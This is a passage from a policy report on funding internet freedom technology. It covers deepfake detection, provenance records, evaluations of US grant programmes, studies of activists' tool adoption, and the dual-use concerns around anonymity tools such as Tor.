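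The American money went to more experimental work. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a programme called Semantic Forensics. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from the programme and found AUCs of 0.30 to 0.57 on political images and 0.51 to 0.66 on videos. The code is open, but a reporter would need technical help to run it, and the results would be of almost no use.

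Lin and colleagues point out that the researchers designed these detectors for particular kinds of fake, often from a single type of generator. SemaFor has also ended, so the detectors may no longer receive updates. The programme may have been good research, but it did not leave journalists with a working service. A new fund could easily repeat that outcome if it pays to develop detectors but not to maintain them.

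EU money also helped to pay for DF26. The collection can't help a reporter on deadline, but it gives developers and funders an independent way to find out when a detector has become outdated. After Chandra and colleagues retrained open-source detectors on part of their collection, the detectors reached 75% accuracy on video and 86% on audio, close to the best commercial results of 78% and 89%. The researchers suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their training data, which public money could help to match.

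Privacy should be a condition of any such grant. Under TrueMedia.org's terms, nothing users shared was private, and the organisation and its partners could use it. Much of Deepfake-Eval-2024 comes from those users' uploads. That may be acceptable for a viral clip, but not for an unpublished recording from a frightened witness. FotoForensics, a free website for examining images, doesn't guarantee the privacy of public uploads either. By its own description, Forensically, a similar tool, never sends images off the user's computer. It was also the most accurate of the three forensic tools tested by Rettinger and colleagues, at 78%, so a private tool need not be less accurate.

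On this evidence, public money would do the most good by paying for experts whom journalists can reach quickly, fresh test and training data in neglected languages, and tools that run on the user's own device. It would be better for independent groups to judge what is real, since a government office that did so would invite accusations of censorship.

### Provenance records

A provenance record reverses the task: a camera or app attaches evidence of a file's origin from the start, so that nobody has to look for signs of AI later. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In simplified form, it works like this:

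1. The camera calculates a hash of the image or video.
2. It puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the time and the type of device, and signs the record with a private key.
3. If someone crops or brightens the picture in a compatible app, the app adds the change to the record and signs it again.
4. A viewer's software checks the signatures and recalculates the hash. If someone has changed the picture without recording the change, the hash doesn't match.

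A valid signature, unlike a detector's score, does not become less reliable when a better generator appears. But it only shows that the file came from whoever controls the key and has not changed since it was signed. If someone points a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, the recording will still carry a valid signature.

Social media platforms may also rewrite a file's metadata when they process an upload, according to anlen and Wojciak. The version that millions of people see may then carry no record, even if the person who filmed it did everything right. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling some content could lead people to trust misleading content that has no label. Richings and colleagues write that watermarks, which are hidden signals that a generator adds to its output, work as a general solution only if nearly every developer adopts them, and that a well-funded attacker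 can train a model to remove or imitate them.

For people at risk, the greatest danger is that a record identifies the person who filmed. It can do so even without including a name or location. Suppose an activist publishes ten protest videos anonymously and her phone signs them all with the same key. If police link one video to her, perhaps because a street camera shows her filming, they can attribute the other nine to her. If they seize the phone and find the key on it, they have stronger evidence than a detector could give them.

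Changing the key for every video would break that link, but it would also prevent viewers from recognising a source that has been reliable before. Removing the location protects the activist but also removes the detail that could prove where the beating happened. It is safer for her to give the signed original to a newsroom she trusts, which checks it and publishes a copy under its own signature. The newsroom then has to protect the original from hackers and court orders, so this works best if the newsroom is outside the country.

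A fund that supports provenance tools should therefore insist that they leave names and locations out of their records unless the user adds them, and that they show users exactly what a record contains before it is shared. The fund should also oppose rules that treat unsigned footage as suspect. People with old phones could not comply, and many of those with the most to fear from their government would have good reason not to.

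## What have evaluations of internet freedom programmes found?

Evaluations of American internet freedom programmes show that grantees delivered tools and training, that many people used the tools, and that partner organisations were mostly satisfied. They do not show that police arrested fewer activists, that journalists' sources were safer, or that politics became freer. The two most detailed studies date from 2022 and 2023, before the cuts of 2025, and do not cover European funds.

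A programme's outputs are the things it delivers, such as a VPN or a training course, and its outcomes are the resulting changes in people's lives, such as greater safety. User numbers fall between the two, because opening a VPN is a change in what someone does but doesn't prove that the VPN helped them.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor's Foreign Assistance* (2018) sets a higher standard for an "impact evaluation", which must measure how much of a change the programme itself caused. This requires a comparison group, such as similar activists who did not get the tool, and neither of the two detailed studies had one.

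### DevTech's study of State Department grants

The broader of the two is *Evaluation of the Internet Freedom Portfolio Activities* (2022), which the State Department's human rights bureau, DRL, commissioned from the consulting firm DevTech Systems. DRL ran 88 internet freedom programmes between 2015 and 2021 and chose 16 of them for DevTech to examine. DevTech read grant documents, held interviews and focus groups, convened an expert panel and ran an anonymous online survey. On the technology grants, it consulted four grantees, seven outside experts and five DRL staff, but no users of the tools.

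DRL may have had good reasons for its choice, such as protecting grantees in dangerous countries, but the results cannot be generalised to the whole portfolio. If all 16 programmes had succeeded but only half of the other 72 had, the overall success rate would be 59%.

DevTech's chapter on technology covers four projects, which it does not name.

| Project | Reported result | What the figures leave out |
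|---|---|---|
| A: a browser and VPN | About 1.8 million downloads during the grant; about 35 million monthly users later | Who paid to run it after the grant ended |
| B: a tool for getting past censorship | 78,693 users in March 2021, 201,570 in May and 125,815 in July | Why so many people left after May |
| C: support for developers of privacy tools | Feedback from more than 480 people at risk, through 59 trainers from 26 countries | How many people used the tools |
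| D: protection from attacks that flood a website with traffic | 405 civil society sites protected by the end of 2019, with 70–80 million readers a year | How many sites would otherwise have gone offline |

DevTech judged the grants highly effective by two of DRL's measures, the number of tools supported and their average monthly users. No grantee reported on a third measure, contributions from outside volunteers. The tool counts are also inconsistent, since DevTech says in one place that Project C supported eight tools and in another that it supported 16. DevTech acknowledges that DRL mostly tracks outputs in this area. The US had been funding this kind of work for more than a decade when DevTech recommended that DRL consider a formal plan for monitoring and evaluating the whole portfolio. DevTech then learned that DRL had already started on one.

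DRL can take only part of the credit for the 35 million monthly users, the most impressive result in the study. Average daily downloads rose by 104% after the grantee released the VPN, so the grant probably attracted new users, although downloads also jumped during publicity campaigns. The much larger growth came after the grant ended. DevTech links some of it to a recent conflict, during which more than 1.3 million people used the tool in a single day, and to protests in another country where the government had blocked other tools. Some of these people would presumably have found a different VPN if this one had not existed.

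At OTF's reported average of $0.07 per user per month, running the VPN's servers for 35 million users would cost about $29 million a year. The actual cost may have been different, but DRL's grant was over, so other donors, advertisers or paying customers must have covered most of it. Because DevTech kept the tool anonymous, outsiders cannot check who else paid. It seems fair to credit DRL with helping to launch the VPN, and to treat the later growth as a sign that the tool remained useful.

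Two other results come closer to measuring outcomes. After a government blocked an independent publication, its staff used Project B's tool to keep reaching readers, and its audience grew from about 250,000 to 2 million in a couple of weeks. This is one case, and the news that led to the block may have attracted some of those readers anyway. Project D's operators could measure outcomes more directly, because a service that protects websites can log each attack and whether the site stayed online. DRL could ask for those logs without learning anything about the readers.

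DevTech also judged DRL's grants for digital safety, policy advocacy and research effective, but noted that the full effects of advocacy would take time to appear. Grantees complained mainly about money. They said nearly all donors preferred new tools to proven ones, and some said they could not offer specialists even half of what private companies paid. Grantees stand to gain from longer grants, but Project A supports their point, since most of its use came in years the original grant did not cover.

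### USAID's Greater Internet Freedom project

USAID's largest evaluated project, Greater Internet Freedom, paid mainly for training, advocacy and contacts between organisations. It began in August 2020 with $16.2 million for three years. Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media, led a consortium of more than 100 organisations from over 40 countries. An equal split would have given each no more than about $54,000 a year.

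Solovyeva, Coyer and colleagues (2023) assessed the project for USAID in *Greater Internet Freedom Performance Evaluation*. The team, from the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 47 people, 18 from local partner organisations and the rest from USAID, Internews, and the global and regional partners. It also surveyed 48 local partners online.

Most respondents found the project's networks very useful. Local groups formed new regional links where few had existed, such as in Central Asia and Central Africa, while in Latin America the project mostly widened existing networks. Some of these contacts led to joint projects. Partners wanted more in-person meetings and more chances to attend global events. This suggests that a good part of the benefit came from getting to know people, which a software budget would not pay for.

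Local partners had less control over their work. Internews gave the regional partners a list of activities, and they worked with local groups to choose from it and decide each activity's focus and participants. This left some flexibility, but partners were still concerned about standardised activities and their limited say in decisions. They also needed more time and more money for translation. A group whose main problem is police searches of phones at checkpoints, for example, would get little from this arrangement if the list offered nothing on phone searches.

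The project's best evidence of outcomes comes from its advocacy. In several cases, partners analysed a harmful bill, campaigned against it in public and met legislators, and the bill did not pass. Other pressures may also have helped stop these bills. But evaluators can check the public record of legislation and ask legislators why they changed their minds, whereas they cannot ask police about messages they failed to read. Advocacy also depends on legislators who are willing to listen. In more repressive countries, local groups preferred to work through global partners, and some faced state harassment.

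The survey included a question on how likely local partners were to continue working on digital rights and security after the project. The project was still paying them at the time, so their answers could show only what they intended. The Trump administration dismantled USAID two years later, so a follow-up survey of the same 48 organisations would now be a much harder test of whether the work lasted.

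Solovyeva and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They did not have time to include the project's indirect beneficiaries. The third year was unfinished, the partners who answered the survey may not have been typical, and respondents may have told the evaluators what they thought a funder wanted to hear. Some also confused the project's activities with work that other donors had funded.

### Inspections of DRL's grant files

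The inspector general's 2018 report examined whether DRL was supervising its foreign assistance grants, of which internet freedom was only one part. Inspectors selected 13 awards worth $143 million, favouring risky and expensive ones, and compared the paperwork with the department's rules. In seven files, DRL had not updated the risk assessment and monitoring plan every year. For nine awards, staff had not made all the planned site visits, and for six of those they had made fewer than half.

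A staff shortage seems to have been the main cause. DRL's assistance funds had nearly doubled since 2013, but 11 of the 26 government positions in the office that managed them were vacant, partly because of a hiring freeze. The 12 remaining officers who oversaw grants each managed an average of 31 awards. DRL also returned $6.6 million in unspent money to the Treasury over two years, although it could legally have kept most such funds available for longer.

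These failures don't mean the grants themselves failed. The sample was too small and too weighted towards risky awards to show how common such failures were among the roughly 450 awards DRL managed, and the inspectors praised the bureau for protecting grantees from arrest. DRL agreed with all six recommendations, and the State Department OIG now lists five as carried out. But without site visits, DRL had to rely more on what grantees told it, and DevTech later used grantees' figures for several of its main results.

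The inspectors also recorded some progress on measurement. DRL had developed 58 indicators and used 42 of them in 83 grants. It set aside $2.78 million for evaluations in 2018. That was a little over 1% of the roughly $232 million in foreign assistance it had managed the year before, excluding the money it passes to the National Endowment for Democracy, a separate organisation.

An earlier study for DRL, RAND's *Portfolio Assessment of the Department of State Internet Freedom Program*, evaluated the grants as a group, examining their performance, the balance among them and how well they reinforced one another. It also informally assessed what makes a project well run. This kind of assessment can help a funder find gaps and duplication, but it cannot show whether activists are safer, because even a well-balanced set of grants may consist of tools that few people at risk use.

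### The evidence on OTF

In *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code, Congress required the State Department's inspector general to report by January 2023 on whether OTF was "technically sound and cost effective" and whether its work served American interests. No such report appears in the public lists for the year around the deadline, in State Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2022) and the *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2023) that followed. The inspector general may have delivered it at another time or left it off the public lists. The office does withhold some information about sensitive work, and the 2022 list includes an audit of grants related to Iran that it summarised only in a classified annex.

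The same law requires the Open Technology Fund (OTF) to describe the impact of its projects every year. OTF's *FY 2022 Annual Report* (2024) mostly lists the projects it supported and describes threats to internet freedom. Outside accountants recorded no findings in their annual audits of OTF for 2022 to 2025, while its yearly federal spending through USAGM grew from $19.3 million to $52.1 million. The audits are reassuring about fraud and bookkeeping, but they do not test whether tools such as VPNs work.

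State Department OIG's *Review of the U.S. Agency for Global Media Response* (2023) is the closest thing to a public assessment of OTF's tools. It covers the months around Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After the invasion, Russia blocked the websites of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, two US-funded broadcasters. According to OTF's figures, one circumvention tool rose from more than 540,000 monthly users in February 2022 to more than 2.6 million in October, and another from about 79,000 to 2.2 million. The inspectors concluded that OTF continually analysed how well its tools worked against Russian censorship.

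The broadcasters' audience changed much less. USAGM surveys found that 8.9% of Russian adults followed its broadcasters in June 2021 and 10.6% in July 2022, an increase from 10 million people to 11.7 million. Most new VPN users may have wanted something else, such as blocked social media. It is also possible that the audience would have collapsed without the tools, in which case holding it steady was an achievement. The surveys cannot show whether either explanation is right, and their results may be inaccurate because people in a country at war may not tell a stranger what they watch.

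Other evidence suggests that the tools were only part of the explanation. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported that views from Russia of its YouTube videos tripled to nearly 238 million in the first three weeks of the war. A viewer using a VPN normally appears to be in the country where the server is, so most of the viewers counted as Russian were probably not using one.

The largest usage figures are the least informative. When OTF became independent in 2019, USAGM announced that more than two billion people used OTF-supported technology every day. That figure presumably includes everyone who uses WhatsApp and other commercial apps that adopted the encryption developed for Signal. OTF helped pay for that encryption, and the benefit may be enormous, but the figure doesn't show what a further $40 million would achieve.

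Both supporters and critics of OTF have asked for better accounting. Lips (2023), in *Supporting Internet Freedom Through the Open Technology Fund*, urged senators to increase OTF's budget and to require the State Department to publish an annual report on the return from its internet freedom spending. Robbins (2020), in *The Trouble With the Open Technology Fund*, saw budgets, accountability and transparency as the real issues in a dispute between OTF and USAGM.

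### Why outcomes are hard to measure

Good privacy tools collect very little information about their users. The grantees DevTech interviewed recorded users' locations only by country, and one said that users could set up an account without identifying themselves. Evaluators therefore cannot distinguish activists from people who use the tool to watch football, or contact users a year later. One tool with about 35 million users receives some 150 feedback messages a minute. These messages help engineers notice when a censor has blocked the tool, but evaluators cannot learn from them what happened to the senders afterwards.

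Harm that a tool prevents also leaves no record, such as an arrest police would have made if they had read a message. An evaluator could instead compare arrest rates among activists with and without the tool, but this requires a large sample. Suppose police arrest 2% of activists each year because of digital surveillance, and a tool cuts this to 1%. Among 1,000 activists with the tool and 1,000 without it, there would be about 10 and 20 such arrests a year, respectively, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

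The evaluator would need around 2,300 activists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence. The study would also produce a list of about 4,600 activists showing which of them had protected their phones, which would be very useful to the police.

Even ordinary grant records can be dangerous. In 2013, an Egyptian court convicted 43 employees of US-funded organisations. DRL staff told the inspectors in 2018 that the bureau restricted what it shared because some grantees had been at personal risk after American embassies inappropriately passed on information about them. Only 31 of the 64 embassies that answered the question agreed that they could see what DRL was funding in their country. This secrecy protects grantees, but it also shields weak programmes from criticism, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it is doing.

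Several funders may also claim the same user. The State Department gave OTF money for the running costs of circumvention tools, so both could reasonably report everyone who used them. If a VPN has 10 million users and two funders each report all of them, a legislator who adds up the reports will count 20 million. The same person may also be counted under several tools. According to Lips, OTF has reported that more than 30 million people in Iran use its circumvention tools each month, which would be a third of the population. That may be right, but many Iranians switch between VPNs as the government blocks them, and someone who tried three in a month could appear in the total three times.

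Changes in user numbers are also hard to interpret. Use of a VPN may grow because it has improved or because the government has blocked more websites. It may fall because a censor has defeated the VPN or because people no longer need it. National internet freedom scores do not show whether the programmes work either. Freedom House has reported a global decline in internet freedom every year for more than a decade, while spending on these programmes grew, but conditions might have been worse without them. The programmes are also small compared with the governments they work against.

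### Does better access lead to freer politics?

DRL bases its anti-censorship grants on the assumption that giving people access to uncensored information "will have a transformative effect on their personal and political situation". The outside experts DevTech consulted considered the theory behind the grants sound, but some thought the tools benefited "a much smaller group of people than most think". One said that anti-censorship technology did not really protect its users, because people who fear surveillance may avoid sensitive material even when they can reach it.

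Tkacheva, Schwartz and colleagues (2013) examined the political side of this theory in *Internet Freedom and Political Space*. The RAND team studied events of 2011 in Egypt, Syria, China and Russia, looking at freedom of assembly, freedom of expression and the right to cast a meaningful vote. They found that internet freedom could help civil society by bringing more people into coalitions, helping them agree on what to do, and connecting online activists with people backed by institutions.

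Whether this changed policy depended mostly on things software cannot supply. Activists did better when they had access to institutional resources, and their prospects also depended on divisions within the ruling elite, the state's capacity for repression and the extent of the rulers' foreign support. The team studied four countries in one unusually turbulent year, which is a narrow basis for general rules, and examined the effects of the internet rather than of particular grants. Still, the findings give good reason to doubt that a grant for a VPN will have much political effect by itself.

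Tkacheva and colleagues also describe a choice between helping all internet users and helping a few activists. They consider broad access better where civil society has no independence from the state, because people first need somewhere to talk to one another. Training a few activists makes more sense where independent groups already exist and can turn an online campaign into an offline one.

That choice affects how a fund should measure success. Serbia's SHARE Foundation counted 14 spyware targets in roughly the first eight months of 2026, while DevTech's most popular VPN had about 35 million users a month. A fund that ranked its grants by user numbers would always choose the VPN, even in a country where finding spyware on a dozen phones would do more to keep a protest movement going.

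## Why do people at risk often not use the tools built for them?

A DRL grantee's VPN, the most popular in DevTech's evaluation, had about 35 million monthly users, but that count leaves out people who never installed a tool or soon gave up on it. Some of them see little reason to want one. Others want protection, but the tool costs too much, lacks a feature they need, or is useless to them because all their colleagues use WhatsApp.

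### Free uncensored internet for students in Beijing

The best evidence on how much people want such a tool comes from a randomised experiment. Chen and Yang (2019, *The Impact of Media Censorship*) gave university students in Beijing free uncensored internet access for 18 months and recorded which foreign websites they visited.

Sources give sample sizes from about 1,400 to 1,800 because they count students at different stages. According to a near-final draft, Chen and Yang (2018), 1,807 students completed the first survey in November 2015. The researchers left 331 of them out of the random assignment because those students already used a circumvention tool, and assigned the other 1,476. The main sample is the 1,372 of the original 1,807 who completed the last survey in April 2017. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary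 from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives roughly 1,400, presumably rounded up from 1,372.

Two-thirds of the 1,476 students received the tool, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Chen and Yang also chose two-thirds of all the students at random, whether or not they had the tool, and encouraged them to read foreign news for four months. For the first two months, they sent these students newsletters about blocked websites. They then ran four rounds of quizzes with answers in the Chinese edition of the New York Times, and paid students $2.50 for each round they got right.

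| Measure | Tool alone | Tool and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 55% | 69% |
| Weekly time on the New York Times after encouragement ended, averaged over everyone offered the tool | Almost none | About 3.4 minutes |
| Likely to keep uncensored access after the experiment | Nearly 21% | 52% |

Students ignoring their messages doesn't fully explain the low activation rate, because 86% of those who won a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, in the same way activated it within a week. Students who regularly used the circumvention tool without encouragement spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but about half of that time went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites. They may have read about politics on social media, where encryption hid the pages from the researchers, but their time online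 didn't rise when more sensitive news appeared.

The effects of encouragement lasted long after the payments stopped. The extra 3.4 minutes a week was about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes that paying subscribers in the United States spent on the newspaper's site. The encouraged students learned more about censored events and expected slower economic growth in China. On a scale of 0 to 10, their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than among students who had not read uncensored news. SCCEI reports that they were 64% more likely to plan on postgraduate study abroad. Chen and Yang found no change in whether they protested or otherwise confronted the government. That finding fits poorly with DRL's assumption that access to uncensored information transforms people's political situation.

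At the end, 23% of the encouraged students paid a discounted $4.50 a month to renew the tool. The 52% in the table also includes those who said they would buy a different tool.

Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what foreign news could tell them, although they can't rule out that reading it became a habit. Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), "We need to tell people where to look." But the newsletters had already done that for two months with little effect. Reading rose only when the quizzes gave students a small reward for visiting the site.

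This method would be expensive on a large scale. A student who got every quiz right earned $10, enough to keep one person's VPN running for almost 12 years at OTF's reported average of $0.07 per user per month. If a foreign government paid Chinese citizens to read a foreign newspaper, Beijing could also easily call them paid agents. It may be more practical to start with something people already miss. Chen and Yang cite earlier research showing that China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014 prompted many users to get circumvention tools and then visit other blocked sites for the first time.

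The students differed from activists because the researchers left out 331 people, including anyone who had already wanted uncensored access enough to arrange it, and many activists would probably have been in that group. The experiment also measured interest in news rather than the need to hide messages from the police. The students also faced little legal danger. When the experiment began, no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPN use, and the researchers knew of no charges against anyone for merely browsing blocked sites. The results are therefore a strong reason not to judge a mass subsidy by how many people have access, but they are much weaker evidence about why an activist would turn down an encrypted messenger.

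### What activists used in Sudan

Studies of activists are much smaller. Guntrum (2024) surveyed 34 activists in Myanmar and interviewed 16 after the 2021 coup. *Defensive Technology Use by Political Activists During the Sudanese Revolution* (Daffalla, Simko and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 13 people who took part in the 2018–19 uprising against Omar al-Bashir. Such studies are too small to show how common a practice is, but they can explain why people chose it.

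The Sudanese activists readily saw the value of a VPN. When the government blocked Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp in December 2018, they quickly turned to VPNs or moved to Telegram, which remained available. Some kept their VPNs for privacy after the block ended. Sometimes a VPN stopped working, and people looked for another or gave up.

The activists were more wary of specialised tools. One technically experienced activist opposed publicising Tor because they believed that just minimising the browser window could expose a user. Daffalla and colleagues treat this as a perceived problem, but a belief can put people off a tool even if it is mistaken.

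Most of the activists' defences were simple. They deleted messages and logged out of social media before a protest, hid apps using features already on their phones, and spoke in code. Nine of the 13 mentioned burner phones. These methods took time and destroyed information they might have wanted to keep, but Daffalla and colleagues judged them largely sufficient against the Sudanese security services.

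That judgement may be too favourable, because the researchers could only interview people who had survived the uprising and were willing to talk. The activists also misunderstood some of their protections. Nine mentioned linking their accounts to a foreign phone number, and some used foreign SIM cards because they believed Sudan's government could not intercept the texts. Daffalla and colleagues warn that a foreign SIM may not have prevented this.

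In June 2019 the authorities cut off mobile internet for about five weeks, and several activists tried device-to-device apps such as FireChat. The apps were made for this situation, but the activists largely failed to get them working. Some found the apps buggy or confusing. Others couldn't download them once the internet was off, or had too few people nearby using the same app. Eleven of the 13 activists mentioned people falling back on texts and ordinary calls, although 12 believed the government could read or hear them.

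### Why people who want protection still go without

People may not use a secure tool if it doesn't fit their work. DevTech Systems describes a feedback session at which the developer of an encrypted email tool watched people refuse to use it because it couldn't send encrypted attachments. The developer soon released a version that could. An activist who needs to send photographs of injuries or scanned court papers has little use for email without attachments, however strong the encryption. Finding this seemingly obvious problem took a grant that brought users and developers together.

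In *Use of digital security tools by human rights defenders in African contexts*, Ilori (2025) surveyed, with OTF's support, 41 human rights defenders in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Senegal and Zimbabwe, and the developers of 11 tools. Most of the defenders had never dealt with a developer, though 90% of the developers were keen to work with defenders. The developers said that small teams and limited money made it hard to translate their tools and act on feedback.

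A messenger is only useful if the people someone needs to reach also have it. Abu-Salma and colleagues, cited by Daffalla and colleagues, found that recommendations from people's immediate social circle were among the main reasons for adopting a communication tool. Ilori found that low use among colleagues made secure communication difficult. Suppose ten organisers each have an 80% chance of installing a new messenger and keeping it. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten could use it together would be about 11%. Friends influence one another, so the odds may be better if a respected member switches first. But one person who can't or won't switch may keep the whole group on WhatsApp.

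This also affects how many tools a fund should support. DRL funds many so that a censor cannot disable all of them at once, but DevTech found that the number makes it harder for people to choose a tool and learn to use it. For VPNs, the variety is probably worth the trouble, because one person can switch without asking anyone else. With messengers, each additional app may split a group whose members need to use the same one.

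More than half of the defenders in Ilori's survey had serious problems such as unreliable internet, expensive data, old devices and power cuts. Many relied on WhatsApp and Facebook because those were the services they could easily reach. They wanted tools that were affordable, worked offline and came in local languages. One of DRL's circumvention tools is available in more than 40 languages, which a small team would struggle to match.

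Some people don't have a phone to themselves. A grantee told DevTech that women in more patriarchal societies may lack a private device, and that parents and carers may share theirs with the household. Even a woman with her own phone may not be free to decide what goes on it. A relative who picks it up can read her encrypted messages, and may ask why she has the app. Being able to hide or quickly erase a conversation may be more useful to her than stronger encryption.

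US sanctions added another obstacle in Sudan. People needed a VPN to download or update apps from Apple's store, and they couldn't buy paid apps or features from Google's. The US government was therefore making it harder for Sudanese activists to get the kind of software that its own internet freedom programmes funded. Exempting security apps from the sanctions would have cost far less than developing a new app, but it would have helped only if Apple and Google had acted on the exemption.

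According to Ilori, surveillance laws in African countries usually require internet providers to give the state access to private communications, while limiting the use of encryption and anonymity tools. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fear of the authorities discourages defenders from using security tools that might attract more attention. This caution may be sensible, since one expert told DevTech that a specialised tool could show the authorities that its user is "engaged in freedom protecting activities". Another said that if only activists use a tool, "they are very easy to spot".

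How strongly an app suggests that its user is an activist depends on how many other people use it. Suppose a city has a million phone owners, of whom 1,000 are activists. If 300 activists and 100 other people use a specialised app, police who find it on a phone have a 75% chance of having caught an activist. If 600 activists and 49,400 other people use Signal, the chance is 1.2%, even though twice as many activists use it. Funders who keep a tool aimed narrowly at human rights defenders, as DRL prefers, should therefore check whether having the app could put someone in danger.

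**Distrust of the funder.** There is less direct evidence that people reject a tool because of who paid for it, but a foreign connection is clearly dangerous. A defender in the Democratic Republic of the Congo told Ilori that people there were afraid to speak freely in case the authorities labelled them collaborators with rebels or with Rwanda. Egypt convicted 43 employees of US-funded organisations, which shows that foreign money can lead to prosecution as well as suspicion. A fund can keep government logos out of an app, but it shouldn't hide the source of the money, because activists need to know it to judge their own risk.

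### Do activists use AI tools?

Most of the evidence on AI is about what activists want rather than what they use. The CANVAS survey that found wide interest in learning about AI also found that 91% of respondents wanted continuing education in it, though CANVAS's *Closing the Gap* doesn't state how many people answered. The figure may justify offering a course, but it doesn't show that people would install a private assistant or keep using one.

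CANVAS also describes organisations that already use AI. HURIDOCS, a nonprofit that builds software for human rights groups, uses it to organise and analyse evidence of abuses, and fact-checking groups use it to examine claims. In both cases, a few staff can learn the tool and share the results, and the people they help don't have to install anything. This may be a more realistic way for many activists to benefit from AI than putting a model on every phone.

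Private AI assistants have an advantage over new messengers because one person can use them without persuading colleagues to join. Their main competitors are ordinary chatbots, which may be free and give better answers. A journalist on deadline may well paste a sensitive document into the familiar service, just as the people at the email session preferred tools that could send attachments. Before paying for wide distribution, a fund could give a private assistant to a few newsrooms and check after six months how many still use it for confidential work. Fact-checkers' trouble with deepfake detectors' confidence scores suggests that the trial should also test whether users understand the assistant's output.

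### Training, emergency help and protection inside popular apps

Only 20% of the defenders in Ilori's survey had advanced digital security skills. Training improves what people know. In one of the DRL projects that DevTech studied, every participant improved, and skills rose by 46% between tests before and after training, against a target of 25%. But a test soon after a course can't show whether people still protect their accounts a year later, when they are tired or in a hurry.

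The same project carried out 30 security audits, in which specialists examined an organisation's practices and gave it a detailed list of recommended changes. The target was for 60% of the audited organisations to improve their security substantially. None of those that joined a midterm evaluation call reported doing so. They may have made changes later, and those that skipped the call may have done better. Still, this is a poor result for expert advice tailored to each organisation. Recommendations give overworked staff more to do, so a funder should set aside money and technical help for carrying them out.

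The figures for emergency help are better. A DRL grantee made 180 small grants to people and groups under threat. The grants could pay for replacement phones, software or a journalist's legal fees. Of the recipients who answered a survey, 98% said the help had dealt directly with the threat, and 79% felt safer. People who have just received money may be reluctant to criticise the help, and DevTech had no comparison group. But people who ask for help in a crisis already want it, so an emergency service doesn't have to persuade them to prepare for a danger that may not come.

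Local experts can also correct a funder's assumptions. Another DRL grantee set up regional "threat labs" to investigate attacks on civil society groups and help them respond. The labs expected sophisticated malware but found that phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful link, was a huge problem. One lab found that a government's COVID-tracking app worked as spyware. The government withdrew the app and developed a safer one, which also protected people the lab had never worked with. The project helped 234 organisations in emergencies, against a target of 15, but the low target makes this result hard to judge. The project also had trouble finding suitable partners in the Middle East and North Africa.

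Training and emergency help can reinforce each other. Some defenders installed a grantee's security app during digital safety training, then used its features for physical emergencies when they were kidnapped. This worked only because the app was already on their phones. Some activists in Sudan, by contrast, tried to download offline messengers after the internet had gone down.

Building protection into apps that people already use avoids many of these problems. When WhatsApp adopted the encryption developed for Signal, defenders who couldn't persuade their colleagues to leave WhatsApp gained protection for their messages without doing anything. The circumvention tool that helped a blocked publication reach 2 million readers was built into news apps, so readers needed no extra download or permission. Apple's spyware warnings also reach people who have installed nothing extra, and in August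 2026 they led 12 people in Serbia to contact the SHARE Foundation.

This approach has limits. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't hide who contacted whom, and a company can refuse to add a feature or later remove it. New specialised tools will still be needed where no popular app can do the job, as with spyware forensics. But Daffalla and colleagues recommend adding offline messaging to mainstream chat apps instead of relying on separate ones. Millions of people would then have it on their phones before a blackout began, and police who found it on a phone would learn very little about the owner.

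## Do the tools also help criminals and repressive states?

An app that protects millions of people without identifying them will also protect some criminals. This is the dual-use objection to public funding, and it is most serious for anonymity tools. Tor can hide websites as well as their visitors. These sites, called onion or hidden services, can be reached only through Tor, so police cannot easily find the server or its owner. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey in which researchers found child sexual abuse material on 206 of 1,171 onion services, or 17.6%. The researchers concluded that support for developing hidden services should stop. In later measurements, child sexual abuse sites were the most visited onion services.

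The US government has helped fund Tor. A taxpayer could reasonably ask why a government should fund software that shields people who abuse children, especially when it was designed so that nobody can easily identify its users. The harm falls on the abused children, while the benefits go mostly to other people.

A repressive state can use the same tools. After Russian hackers attacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security published a list of internet addresses it associated with them. The list included hundreds of Tor gateways, according to the Daily Dot's *Tor Project addresses servers allegedly used by Russian hackers*. Many people share each gateway, so an address on the list is weak evidence about any one user, which is also why a state's hackers might want to use Tor.

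A report to the UN Human Rights Council compares the internet to the telephone, which people can use either to report a crime or to plan one. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much legitimate and criminal use a particular tool makes possible. Phone companies can also usually tell police who made a call, while Tor is designed so that its operators cannot identify its users. It is more useful for a funder to ask whether criminals would be worse off without the grant.

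### RAND's comparison with other tools

Members of the US Congress raised this concern about DRL's grants, and DRL paid the research organisation RAND to examine it. Romanosky, Libicki and colleagues (2015), in *Internet freedom software and illicit activity*, considered the benefits of the funded tools and looked for actual and potential illicit uses. They also compared the tools with similar ones that DRL had not funded and examined safeguards that might limit abuse. The funded projects included VPNs, device-to-device networks and protection against attacks that flood websites with traffic.

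For each tool, the team asked whether it solved a communication problem for criminals, whether it gave them a material advantage, and whether they could reasonably get it. The team concluded that DRL's support had not made illicit use more likely, relative to the alternatives. Libicki explained in a press release, Dark Reading's *RAND* (2015), that criminals often face less surveillance than dissidents under authoritarian governments, that other tools are easier to get, and that some criminals build their own.

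This is the right comparison for a funder, since ending a grant to one VPN would not stop a fraudster who can choose from dozens. But it doesn't show that criminals never use the funded tools. The researchers relied on public information, interviews with grantees and documents from DRL. Romanosky said there was "little reported evidence" that the tools materially helped crime, but a good anonymity tool makes such evidence hard to collect.

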